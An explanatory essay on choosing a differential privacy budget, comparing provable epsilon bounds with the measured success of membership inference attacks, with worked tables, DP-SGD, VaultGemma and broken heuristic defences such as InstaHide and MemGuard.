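# Choosing a differential privacy budget from measured attack risk, and why a provable bound may still be worth keeping

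## What a privacy budget promises and what an attack measures

Differential privacy is a mathematical property of procedures that compute something from personal data and publish the result, such as counting the patients with a certain diagnosis or training a language model. If a procedure has this property, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a set factor, which limits how much the result can reveal about that person. The procedure adds random noise somewhere between the raw data and the output to mask any one person's contribution. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016; first version 2006) laid out the definition, which has since spread to technology companies and the 2020 US census.

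Epsilon, also called the privacy budget, sets the factor. A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection but requires more noise. The mathematics doesn't determine its value. Dwork and colleagues call it "a parameter chosen by policy", and choosing it has proved hard. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, points out that real deployments often use values so large that the guarantee, taken literally, would allow an attacker to become almost certain about a person. The post adds that practical attacks on such systems mostly perform poorly anyway, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

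One way to choose epsilon is to run the known attacks at several values, plot how much leaks and how useful the output remains, and pick a point that looks acceptable. But somebody may invent a better attack after the data or model is released, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Whether the experiment is still worth trusting depends on what epsilon guarantees and what an attack measures, which are different kinds of thing.

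### The definition

Write A for the procedure and D for a dataset. Another dataset D′ is a neighbour of D if the two are identical except that one of them has a single extra record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When delta is zero, an epsilon of 0.1 gives a factor e^ε of about 1.11, so any output is at most 11% more likely with a given person in the data than without. The factor grows exponentially, to 2.7 at an epsilon of 1 and about 22,000 at 10. Because the inequality covers every pair of neighbours, it holds for even the most unusual record anyone could add. It also constrains the output itself, whatever method people use to analyse it, so it holds against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and already knows every other record.

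Delta is a small additive allowance for outcomes in which the epsilon limit may fail. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) notes that a procedure that picks one record at random and publishes it whole satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n, where n is the number of records. The person whose record is published gets no privacy, so the usual advice is to keep delta far below 1/n. In the worst case, according to Google Research's guide *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), each record has a probability δ of exposure, so the expected number of people exposed is δ times n. With a million records and a delta of one in a million, that is one person. Common noise-adding methods don't fail in this all-or-nothing way, because a somewhat looser limit still applies where they exceed epsilon.

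Reported epsilon values are comparable only if they use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Some papers define neighbours as datasets that differ by replacing one record, which amounts to one removal plus one addition. At the same epsilon, this guarantee is roughly twice as strong as one where neighbours differ by a single addition or removal.

The bigger choice is the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record. In the blog's invented example, the same model trained on hospital data has an epsilon of 2 for a single diagnosis, 7 for a single visit and 21 for a whole person. Three quarters of the patients came only once, so their epsilon is 7, and the 21 applies only to people with several visits. Moving from a small unit to a large one can weaken the guarantee greatly. Ponomareva and colleagues take a model with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻²⁴ per training example, and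 suppose that one user may contribute up to 20 examples. The standard conversion then gives an epsilon of 40 and a delta of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per user.

Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to an attacker's knowledge. It isn't meant to limit what the attacker can infer about that person from general patterns in the data. Dwork and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows that Alice smokes. When a study shows that smoking is linked to lung disease, the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk, but would have reached the same conclusion if she had never taken part.

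### A count with noise

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain diagnosis, and the true number is 120. One person can change this count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the sensitivity. The standard method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by epsilon.

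At an epsilon of 1, the noise scale is 1, so the published figure misses the true count by 1 on average and by less than about 3 in 95% of cases. At an epsilon of 0.1, the scale and the average miss are both 10. If a clinic has 120 patients with a condition, its published figure would then fall between roughly 90 and 150 with 95% probability. That error is large relative to the clinic's count, but it hardly matters for a national registry with a count of 120,000, because the noise depends on epsilon and not on the size of the count. Large datasets can therefore use small budgets and still publish accurate figures.

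The recipe satisfies the definition with delta at zero. The probability density of publishing some value y is proportional to exp(−ε × |y − true count|). If the true count is 121 instead of 120, the distance from y changes by at most 1, whatever y is, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

Post-processing is one of two properties that make the definition usable for more than a single count. It means that anything later computed from the published output, without going back to the raw data, keeps the same guarantee. An attacker therefore can't weaken the protection by analyzing the noisy 120 further or by combining it with other files.

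Composition means that several differentially private releases from the same data are still differentially private when taken together, but with a larger budget. In the simplest version, the epsilons and deltas add. If the hospital publishes ten noisy versions of the count at an epsilon of 0.1 each, the total is 1, since a reader can average the ten figures and cancel much of the noise. Older techniques often lack this property. For example, Cyffers (2025) points out in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that k-anonymity, which makes each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 others, can break when applied twice to the same data.

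### From epsilon to what an attacker gains

Take an attacker who knows every record except the target's and has some prior suspicion that the target is in the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the output equal the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier that output is with the target present than with the target absent. The definition caps this ratio at e^ε. So, with delta at zero:

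posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds

A suspicion of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. At an epsilon of 7, those odds can rise by a factor of about 1,097, to about 122 to 1, which is a suspicion of just over 99%.

The same inequality limits any test for membership. Think of an attack as a rule that looks at the output and answers "member" or "not a member". The outputs that lead to "member" form a set S. If the target is in the data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), the share of members it names correctly. If the target isn't, the probability is its false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly names as members. Put S into the definition and out comes

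TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

which Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) use in *That which we call private* to connect attacks with budgets. Here is what the two formulas leave open at a few values of epsilon, with delta at zero:

| Epsilon | e^ε | A 10% suspicion can rise to | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 15% |
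| 7 | 1,097 | 99.2% | 99.9% |

In the bottom row, e^ε × FPR exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the true positive rate. The 99.9% comes instead from the corresponding inequality for missed members, which Sarwate and colleagues also state. Tighter conversions exist for particular kinds of noise.

These are upper limits, and how close an attacker gets to them depends on the situation. Suppose each person in a survey about drug use flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no at random. A drug user says yes with probability 75% and a non-user with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Ted is writing things' *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* shows that an initial suspicion of 50% can then move anywhere between 25% and 75%.

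Cyffers extends the scheme to a question with 3,790 possible answers, such as a person's favourite emoji. At an epsilon of 1.1, the reply is wrong 99.92% of the time. For the reply to be true 75% of the time, as in the drug survey, epsilon has to be about 9.3. Cyffers concludes that a budget that looks reckless for a yes-or-no question can be moderate for one with many possible answers. That seems right if the attacker starts with no idea of the answer. But if the attacker has already narrowed the candidates to two emoji, a reply that matches one of them shifts the odds between them by the full e^ε, a factor of more than 11,000. Large budgets do harm when the attacker has side information, and the person who sets the budget rarely knows what side information attackers have.

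### Kinds of attack, and how to score them

Membership inference, the attack in the formulas above, means deciding whether a given record was in the data. If the dataset contains only patients with one disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. Attribute inference fills in a missing field of a partly known record, for instance a patient's genotype from the rest of the medical file. Reconstruction recovers the content of records from published outputs, and for machine learning models it is usually called training data extraction. Dwork and colleagues recount the classic result by Dinur and Nissim that if a database answers unrestricted counting questions with too little noise, an attacker can correctly rebuild all but perhaps 0.01% of its entries.

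Membership inference gets most of the attention because it is the easiest of these attacks to succeed at. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that an attacker who guesses attributes better for people in the training data than for people in general can use that ability to infer membership. A limit on membership inference therefore also limits attribute inference, at least the part that comes from the person's own record. Again, this doesn't cover what an attacker could infer about Alice's lungs from other people's data. There is no proof of the converse, that an attacker who can infer membership can also infer attributes.

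Researchers usually test membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must guess which kind of record it is. The simplest strategy, which Yeom and colleagues proposed, uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests that the record was in the training set.

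For years, papers scored membership inference attacks by average accuracy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) explain why this is misleading in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Yet the first attack is a serious breach for a known group of people, while the second is useless.

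Against an image classifier, the loss attack was 60% accurate overall, but it could not reliably identify members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members. Most of its accuracy came from recognising non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, and they built an attack that does about ten times better than earlier ones on that measure. It trains many extra models, some with the target record and some without, and compares the record's loss across the two groups.

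When an attack classifies someone as a member, the odds that the person is a member are multiplied by TPR divided by FPR. A TPR of 60% at an FPR of 40% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 0.1% multiplies them by 100, even though the second attack misses nine out of ten members.

### Training a model with noise

The standard method for machine learning is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), in the form that *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presented. Ordinary training repeats three steps: take a batch of examples, compute the gradient (the direction in which to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors), and move the parameters slightly in that direction. DP-SGD changes these steps as follows.

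1. Draw a random batch, including each training example with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient g separately for each example.
3. Clip it. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C; in symbols, multiply g by min(1, C/‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
5. Take the step, and enter its privacy cost in a running account.

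Clipping ensures that no single example can move the sum of gradients by more than C, just as one person could change the hospital's count by at most 1. Noise proportional to C can therefore hide any one example's contribution. Composition extends the guarantee to the thousands of training steps, and post-processing extends it to the finished model and everything it later produces. The noise is added during training because nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can shift the final parameters of a neural network, and adding enough noise to those parameters for the worst case would wreck the model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still describes the method with the same clipping and noise.

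The accounting method used in the last step can change epsilon several-fold. Abadi and colleagues calculated epsilon for a run with 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, a noise multiplier σ of 4 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. It was about 9.34 with the best composition theorem available until then, and 1.26 with their own method, the moments accountant. The training run and the noise were the same in both calculations, so the lower figure came entirely from a better proof.

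DP-SGD lowers accuracy and takes more effort than ordinary training. Computing a separate gradient for every example takes more computation and memory, and results are sensitive to the clipping limit, the noise, the learning rate and the batch size, as *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, Cyffers cites about 90% accuracy for the best ordinary models and 39.2% for one trained entirely with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8. Accuracy losses like this explain why practitioners, according to Ponomareva and colleagues, typically keep epsilon below 1 for simple statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning.

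### Upper limits, lower limits and two curves

A model's actual leakage lies between the upper limit given by a proof and the lower limit given by an attack. A better proof can bring the upper limit down, as the moments accountant did, and a better attack can push the lower limit up, but neither changes what a published model leaks. Relying on a loose proof means adding more noise than necessary, while relying on a weak attack can mean exposing people without knowing it.

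Erlingsson and colleagues provide the numbers needed to draw both curves. They trained a simple classifier on Purchase-100, a standard test set of shopping records, at five noise levels. They then ran the loss attack at an FPR of 5%, where blind guessing would also give a TPR of 5%. The right-hand column shows the result of applying the TPR formula and its mirror image to the proved epsilon.

| Proved epsilon | Accuracy relative to a model without noise | TPR of the attack | Highest TPR the proof leaves open |
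|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 14% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 71% | 7.8% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 92% | 8.9% | 100% |

The utility curve shows accuracy at each epsilon, and the leakage curve shows the attack's TPR. To choose a budget, one sets a tolerable limit on one curve, finds the epsilon that meets it, and reads the other curve at that epsilon. Someone who needs at least 70% of the ordinary accuracy would choose an epsilon of 10, where the attack finds 7.8% of members. Keeping the TPR below 6% requires an epsilon of 1, which gives a model that is close to worthless. Given this table, most people would choose 10, and perhaps seriously consider 100, since the attack's TPR rises so little between the two.

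At an epsilon of 10, being named by this attack raises a suspicion from 10% to about 15%, while the proof guarantees only that it won't exceed 99.96%. Privacy audits express this gap in epsilons by converting an attack's success into the smallest budget consistent with it. Erlingsson and colleagues get 0.04 from the difference between TPR and FPR. For the same two rates, the ratio formula gives ln(7.8/5), or about 0.44, before any allowance for sampling error. Either way, the model's true epsilon could be anywhere from a fraction of 1 to 10.

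The lower limit is also reliable only if the test is sound. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that if members and non-members differ for some irrelevant reason, an attack will seem to succeed against a model that leaks nothing. This would happen, for example, if every training image started with a black pixel and every test image with a white one.

The more worrying error is that the leakage column may understate the risk. It comes from the loss attack, which found no members at an FPR of 0.1% on Carlini and colleagues' image classifier, while a better attack found some. A stronger attack on the Purchase-100 models would raise the measured leakage without changing the accuracy, and a choice of 10 might then look careless. No future attack can change the bound in the right-hand column, but at an epsilon of 10 that bound rules out almost nothing.

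## Reading a budget off measured curves: the 2019 classifier experiments

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, drew both curves for more models and over a much wider range of budgets. They found a "huge gap" between the leakage that the proofs allow and the leakage that attacks achieve. No budget gave both a meaningful guarantee and a useful model, but even at budgets large enough for a good model, the attacks mostly revealed fairly little. One could respond by ignoring the guarantee and choosing epsilon from measured attack results. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, describe a tool by Murakonda and Shokri that does this.

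### The experiment

Jayaraman and Evans used two standard datasets. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and they reduced each photograph to 50 numbers. Purchase-100 contains shopping records from 100 types of customer, and Erlingsson and colleagues also used it. From each dataset they took 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 for testing. They trained a logistic regression classifier, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the inputs, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They added noise as in DP-SGD. They tested budgets from 0.01 to 1,000 with a delta of 10⁻⁵ and averaged five runs per setting.

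Jayaraman and Evans did all this under four ways of accounting for the budget. Naive composition adds up the epsilons of the training steps. Advanced composition allows a slightly larger delta so that the total grows more slowly than the number of steps, as long as each step's epsilon is small. Zero-concentrated and Rényi differential privacy track the distribution of the privacy loss (the logarithm of the probability ratio in the definition) and usually give a much smaller total. The moments accountant is a version of the Rényi method. The experiments held epsilon fixed and used each method to calculate the noise, so a tighter method meant less noise, a more accurate model and more leakage.

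Their measure of usefulness is the accuracy loss:

accuracy loss = 1 − (accuracy of the private model ÷ accuracy of the model without noise)

A loss of 0 means that the noise did not reduce accuracy. Leakage is the attack's TPR minus its FPR, so random guessing gives a leakage of 0. If an attack correctly identifies all of 100 members but also labels 30 of 100 non-members as members, the leakage is 0.7.

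They ran two membership attacks. One is the loss attack from Yeom and colleagues, with the average training loss as the cut-off. The other, from Shokri and colleagues, trains several "shadow" models (five here) on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into the shadow models, so they can train another network to tell members from non-members by the confidence scores, then apply it to the target model.

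The table shows results for Rényi accounting, which produced the most accurate models. The last column is calculated from the number of members the attack found in models without noise and the share of its "member" guesses that were right.

| Model and data | Training accuracy without noise | Test accuracy without noise | Accuracy loss with noise | Leakage without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-100 | 22.5% | 15.5% | near 0 at an epsilon of 50 | about 0.11 |
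| Neural network, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 16.8% | about 0.24 at 100, still above 0 at 1,000 | about 0.72 |
| Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | 94.2% | 69.5% | about 0.02 at 1,000 | about 0.23 |
| Neural network, Purchase-100 | 98.2% | 60.5% | near 0 at 1,000 | about 0.41 |

The CIFAR-100 network classified every training photograph correctly but only one in six new ones. Membership attacks exploit this kind of difference. At an epsilon of 1,000, leakage from the Yeom attack was still 0.399 for the network, but only 0.10 for logistic regression.

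The accounting method mattered about as much as the budget. For logistic regression on CIFAR-100, the accuracy loss came close to zero at an epsilon of 50 with Rényi accounting, 500 with zero-concentrated accounting and 1,000 with naive composition. A Rényi budget of 10 and a naive budget of 500 gave about the same accuracy and the same leakage. An epsilon read off such a curve can therefore be interpreted only together with the accounting method used to compute it.

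### Choosing a budget from the curves

Suppose someone wants to release the logistic regression model for CIFAR-100 and will tolerate a leakage of 0.10.

1. Take the more successful attack at each budget. At 1,000, the Shokri attack has a leakage of about 0.08 and the Yeom attack 0.10.
2. Find the budgets that meet the limit. Leakage rises with epsilon, so all of them do, though 1,000 only just.
3. Look at the accuracy curve. The loss is already close to zero at 50, and a larger budget buys nothing. Choose 50.
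4. Check what the proof still guarantees. At an epsilon of 50 the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so it guarantees nothing of practical use.

The network fails the same limit at an epsilon of 1,000. At 100 it has lost 0.24 of its accuracy, which leaves about 12.8% on new photographs, while logistic regression at 50 keeps about 15.5%. It is sensible to drop the network, since it would be only 1.3 points better even without noise. Measured curves are useful for comparisons like this one, which can't be made from epsilon alone.

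### Why the choice is fragile

The last column of the table shows the problem with choosing 50. Without any noise, the Yeom attack found 5,179 of the 10,000 members of the logistic regression model's training set, and 56% of its "member" guesses were right. At an epsilon of 1,000, it found 5,084, and 55% were right. A leakage of 0.10 is roughly what this model shows with no protection. Jayaraman and Evans acknowledge that the low leakage here isn't due to the noise. Either the model has little to leak or the attack is too weak to detect the leakage, and the curve doesn't show which.

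The curve for the CIFAR-100 network is more informative because it shows that noise can reduce leakage at epsilons well beyond the range where any reduction can be proved. Noise at an epsilon of 1,000 cut the leakage from about 0.72 to 0.399, although the theorem gives no guarantee at that value.

The answer also depends on which attacks one runs. The Shokri attack scored 0.277 against the same network, so a team with a limit of 0.3 that ran only this attack would have approved a model that the Yeom attack shows to be over the limit. Jayaraman and Evans warn that "attacks only get better", and stronger membership attacks have appeared since 2019, starting with two in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

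Half of the candidates in the 2019 tests were members, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which the members are a hospital's patients and the candidates are everyone in the city. Against the network without noise, 94% of the attack's "member" guesses were right. With the same TPR and FPR, about 14% would be right if only one candidate in a hundred were a member. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar drop for Carlini and colleagues' much stronger attack when at most 10% of candidates are members and the attacker must set the decision threshold on shadow models.

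The even odds therefore exaggerate the risk from an attacker who searches a whole city. But someone who already has good reason to think a neighbour was in that hospital starts with better than even odds, and even a mostly wrong list can help someone able to investigate the names on it.

The members and non-members also came from the same source. Humphries and colleagues tried cases where they didn't, such as taking all members from one health region and the non-members from the others, and the attacks did significantly better. When a clustering algorithm had split the records into members and non-members, attacks could even succeed perfectly against models with differential privacy. The guarantee still held, but an attacker who learns what kind of patient is in the data can recognise such patients, much as the smoking study let an attacker draw conclusions about Alice. Erlingsson and colleagues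 would call this a flaw in the test, and it is one when the goal is to measure the effect of one record. But the distinction isn't much comfort to a patient whose membership becomes known, and neither epsilon nor the usual test covers that risk.

### How much of the gap comes from a loose formula

The leakage plots include a dashed line for the theoretical limit, e^ε − 1, which Yeom and colleagues had proved. Leakage can never exceed 1, and this line passes 1 at an epsilon of about 0.69, so beyond that point it limits nothing. Humphries and colleagues derived a better limit from the TPR formula and its counterpart for missed members. With delta at zero, these are

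(1 − TPR) + e^ε × FPR ≥ 1

FPR + e^ε × (1 − TPR) ≥ 1

Adding them gives (1 − TPR + FPR) × (1 + e^ε) ≥ 2, and therefore

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The survey of earlier results in *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) lists no tighter limit on an attack's average accuracy.

| Epsilon | e^ε − 1 | (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.46 |
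| 2 | 6.4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 22,025 | 0.9999 |

At budgets up to 1, where the attacks found practically no leakage, the loose formula accounts for between half and two thirds of the reported gap (counting the plotted limit as 1 wherever it is higher). It accounts for about a quarter at 2 and one part in ten thousand at 10. At the budgets that gave useful models, almost none of the gap comes from the formula. Under naive composition, much of it comes from the accounting, since roughly the same noise that gives a budget of 500 under naive composition gives 10 under Rényi accounting. The rest is the difference between the worst attacker the definition allows, who knows every other record, and two simple attacks on ordinary data.

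### What accuracy costs now

The accuracy figures from 2019 are out of date too. Jayaraman and Evans trained their models from scratch, whereas developers now often train first on public images and apply differential privacy only when training on the sensitive ones. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% accuracy at an epsilon of 1 for such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes. Cyffers objects that results like this look better than they should, because the public images often overlap with the supposedly private ones.

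Medical images look less like the images in public datasets, and public pre-training helps less with them. Mokhtari and colleagues tested models on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs for grading diabetic eye disease. They scored each model by the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Their best model without public data scored 63.7 at an epsilon of 1 and 67.4 at 8. A network pre-trained on public data scored 69.3 at an epsilon of 1, 79.2 at 3 and 80.8 at 8, compared with 83.6 without noise.

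A budget of 3 is a fairly easy choice here, because going from 1 to 3 gains about ten points and going from 3 to 8 gains fewer than two. The provable bound is also still meaningful at 3, since it keeps an attacker's 10% suspicion from rising above 70%. On chest X-rays, one model trained without public data scored 78.2 at a budget of 1 and 79.7 at 8, so there is little reason to go above 1. Some medical imaging researchers nevertheless accept far larger budgets.

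Other methods improve the curve by protecting less. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.0% on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1 without public data, while a DP-SGD model in Mokhtari and colleagues' tests reached 69.2% at an epsilon of 3. Rao and colleagues randomise the model's predicted class probabilities during training and treat the labels as public, so their epsilon covers only the images. For chest X-rays labelled by diagnosis, it would leave the diagnosis unprotected. The proof also deserves a close check, because computing the gradient uses the raw image again after the randomisation, which post-processing doesn't cover.

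### VaultGemma

The obvious reference point for language models is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This was possible because each training step averages over about 518,000 text sequences, so the noise needed to hide one of them hardly changes the average.

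The unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google's pipeline splits long documents across sequences and packs short ones together. It can include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. The epsilon of 2 therefore doesn't apply to a whole document or to a person. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the conversion that Ponomareva and colleagues used gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of almost one in a thousand.

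Delta is also less strict than it looks. The training set has 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so delta is about 1/n rather than far below it.

In their post announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. The first claim is a little too strong, because an epsilon of 2 still allows a 10% suspicion to rise to 45%.

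The VaultGemma Team compare the model with a recent one of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
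| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts the lag at roughly five years. The gap ranges from three points on social situations to more than 28 on factual questions. Some of it may come from Gemma 3's newer design and data rather than from the noise.

Differentially private language models seem to be particularly weak on facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma was less factually accurate than Gemma models trained without privacy, including a larger one trained on the same data. They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles about AI products that didn't exist when its original training data were collected. After fine-tuning without noise, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at 8. Before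 fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so the model gained nothing measurable at 8. In a parallel test on science articles, the private model often had better perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, even though its facts were worse, so a utility curve based on perplexity would not have shown the loss of accuracy.

The VaultGemma Team tested leakage by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate copying, while every Gemma model without differential privacy showed some. The test detects only such copying, so it does not cover membership inference or paraphrased facts. But VaultGemma's privacy depends much less on testing than that of the logistic regression model with an epsilon of 50, because an epsilon of 2 limits what even a better attack could extract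 about any single sequence.

### Equal budgets, unequal leakage

A leakage curve has one value for each epsilon. That is right for the hospital's noisy count, because epsilon determines the noise and the noise determines the risk. But in DP-SGD, many combinations of batch size, number of steps and noise give the same epsilon, and the learning rate doesn't affect epsilon. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these combinations leak equally.

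They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Enron emails and Llama 2 models on profiles of invented authors, at budgets from 1 to 16. For Llama 2 they tried 60 combinations of settings at each budget. They kept only models with at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the starting point, then tested whether those models could name each author's genre. At an epsilon of 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 named the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others had learned very little, even though the starting model, data and budget were the same.

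Higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches were all associated with more leakage, and the learning rate had the largest effect. These changes are also the standard advice for improving accuracy at a fixed epsilon, so a team that follows it may increase leakage without any change in its epsilon. For the same total computation, larger batches with fewer steps leaked less.

None of this violates the guarantee. The author data in the example above contained paraphrases of the same profiles, so several records carried the same fact, and an epsilon of 8 per record allows a far larger epsilon for that fact. Hu and colleagues attribute the main mismatch to the fact that differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell whether a record was present, while their tests measure memorisation. The spread between models also grew with epsilon, as expected if a looser limit leaves more room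 for models to differ.

If one model at an epsilon of 8 passes a leakage test, another model at 8, or even one at 4, may fail it. The choice of 50 from the 2019 curves holds at best for the batch size of 200 and learning rate of 0.01 that Jayaraman and Evans used. An audit may not reveal the difference either. Hu and colleagues ran a leading audit method on their models, and its estimates of epsilon had almost no correlation (−0.13) with how much the models had memorised. Where the risks are well understood, they recommend setting limits on both epsilon and measured leakage and tuning the model within both. That means repeating the attacks on the model to be released, after the last change to its training settings.

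## Defences that passed their privacy tests and failed stronger attacks

Repeating the attacks before release helps only if they are strong enough to find a leak. In machine learning they often haven't been, and the clearest cases involve heuristic protections, which have no provable bound and are supported only by tests. These protections are appealing because they preserve accuracy. A defence that stops every known attack and lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points looks better than DP-SGD until someone finds an attack it doesn't stop.

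### InstaHide

Hospitals that want to train a shared model often can't pool their scans. Huang, Song and colleagues (*InstaHide*, 2020) proposed disguising each image so that others could train on it without seeing what it showed. Their method blends a private image with several others, using random weights. In the version they considered strongest, each blend contains two private images and four from a large public collection. The method then flips the sign of each pixel value at random, and repeats the blending and flipping with new random choices for every pass through the training data. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a network trained this way was 89.8% accurate, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training and 72.0% for the DP-SGD result that Huang and colleagues cite.

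They argued that undoing a blend would take too much computation. An attacker would have to find the public images in it, and ten million candidates for each of four places give about 10²⁸ combinations. They also tried several cleverer attacks. A neural network trained to restore the flipped signs left about a quarter of the pixels wrong. A similarity search through 10,000 public images had about a 5% chance of placing any of the right images among its top hundred candidates. They conjectured that it would be hard even to tell which blends contained the same private image, and they published 5,000 encoded images as a challenge.

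Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge the same year with an attack that ran in under an hour. They made the sign flips irrelevant by taking the absolute value of every pixel. Then they trained a neural network to recognise when two blends shared a private image, the task that Huang and colleagues had conjectured to be hard. The network was right 91% of the time, which was enough to sort the blends into groups, one for each private image. Within a group, the shared image stays the same while everything else varies like noise, so they could solve for the image that best fitted all the blends at once. They recovered near-identical copies of all 100 private images. The reconstruction of census records also works by combining many partial releases of the same data.

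The figure of 10²⁸ was a fair estimate of the computation one attack would need, but the successful attack didn't require searching for the public images. Mixing more images into each blend was supposed to increase security, but it helped the new attack because the unwanted images then average out into smoother noise. Releasing only one blend per private image doesn't make the method secure either. In a test with three public images per blend, an attacker who had the public collection could identify all three in 69% of cases and subtract them.

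Carlini and colleagues also proved limits that apply to any scheme of this type. Roughly, if a model can learn to predict an image's label from its disguised version, the disguised versions of differently labelled images must differ detectably. An attacker who can detect such differences for many unrelated labels can tell almost any two disguised images apart. Huang and colleagues added a note to their paper conceding that their security analysis might need revision.

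### Hiding the confidence scores

Many classifiers return a confidence score for each class, and most membership attacks rely on these scores. *MemGuard* (2019) describes a defence that adds noise to the scores before anyone sees them. The noise is designed to fool the attacker's classifier without changing the predicted label, so ordinary users lose very little. In its original evaluation, the defence resisted attackers who could see only the model's answers, and it outperformed earlier defences.

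*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that don't use the model's confidence scores. They submit slightly altered copies of a record, such as a shifted or rotated photograph, and check whether the predicted label stays correct. Training records tend to keep their correct labels under more alteration, because they lie farther from the boundary at which the model switches to another class.

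For logistic regression with two classes, the distance to that boundary contains the same information as the score. The model's confidence is σ(w·x + b), where x is the record, w and b are the learned parameters, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The distance from x to the boundary is (w·x + b)/‖w‖, so anyone who estimates it by trying altered copies of the record can work out the score up to a fixed scale. For neural networks the relationship is only approximate, but the attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues matched the success of attacks that use the scores, and MemGuard barely affected it.

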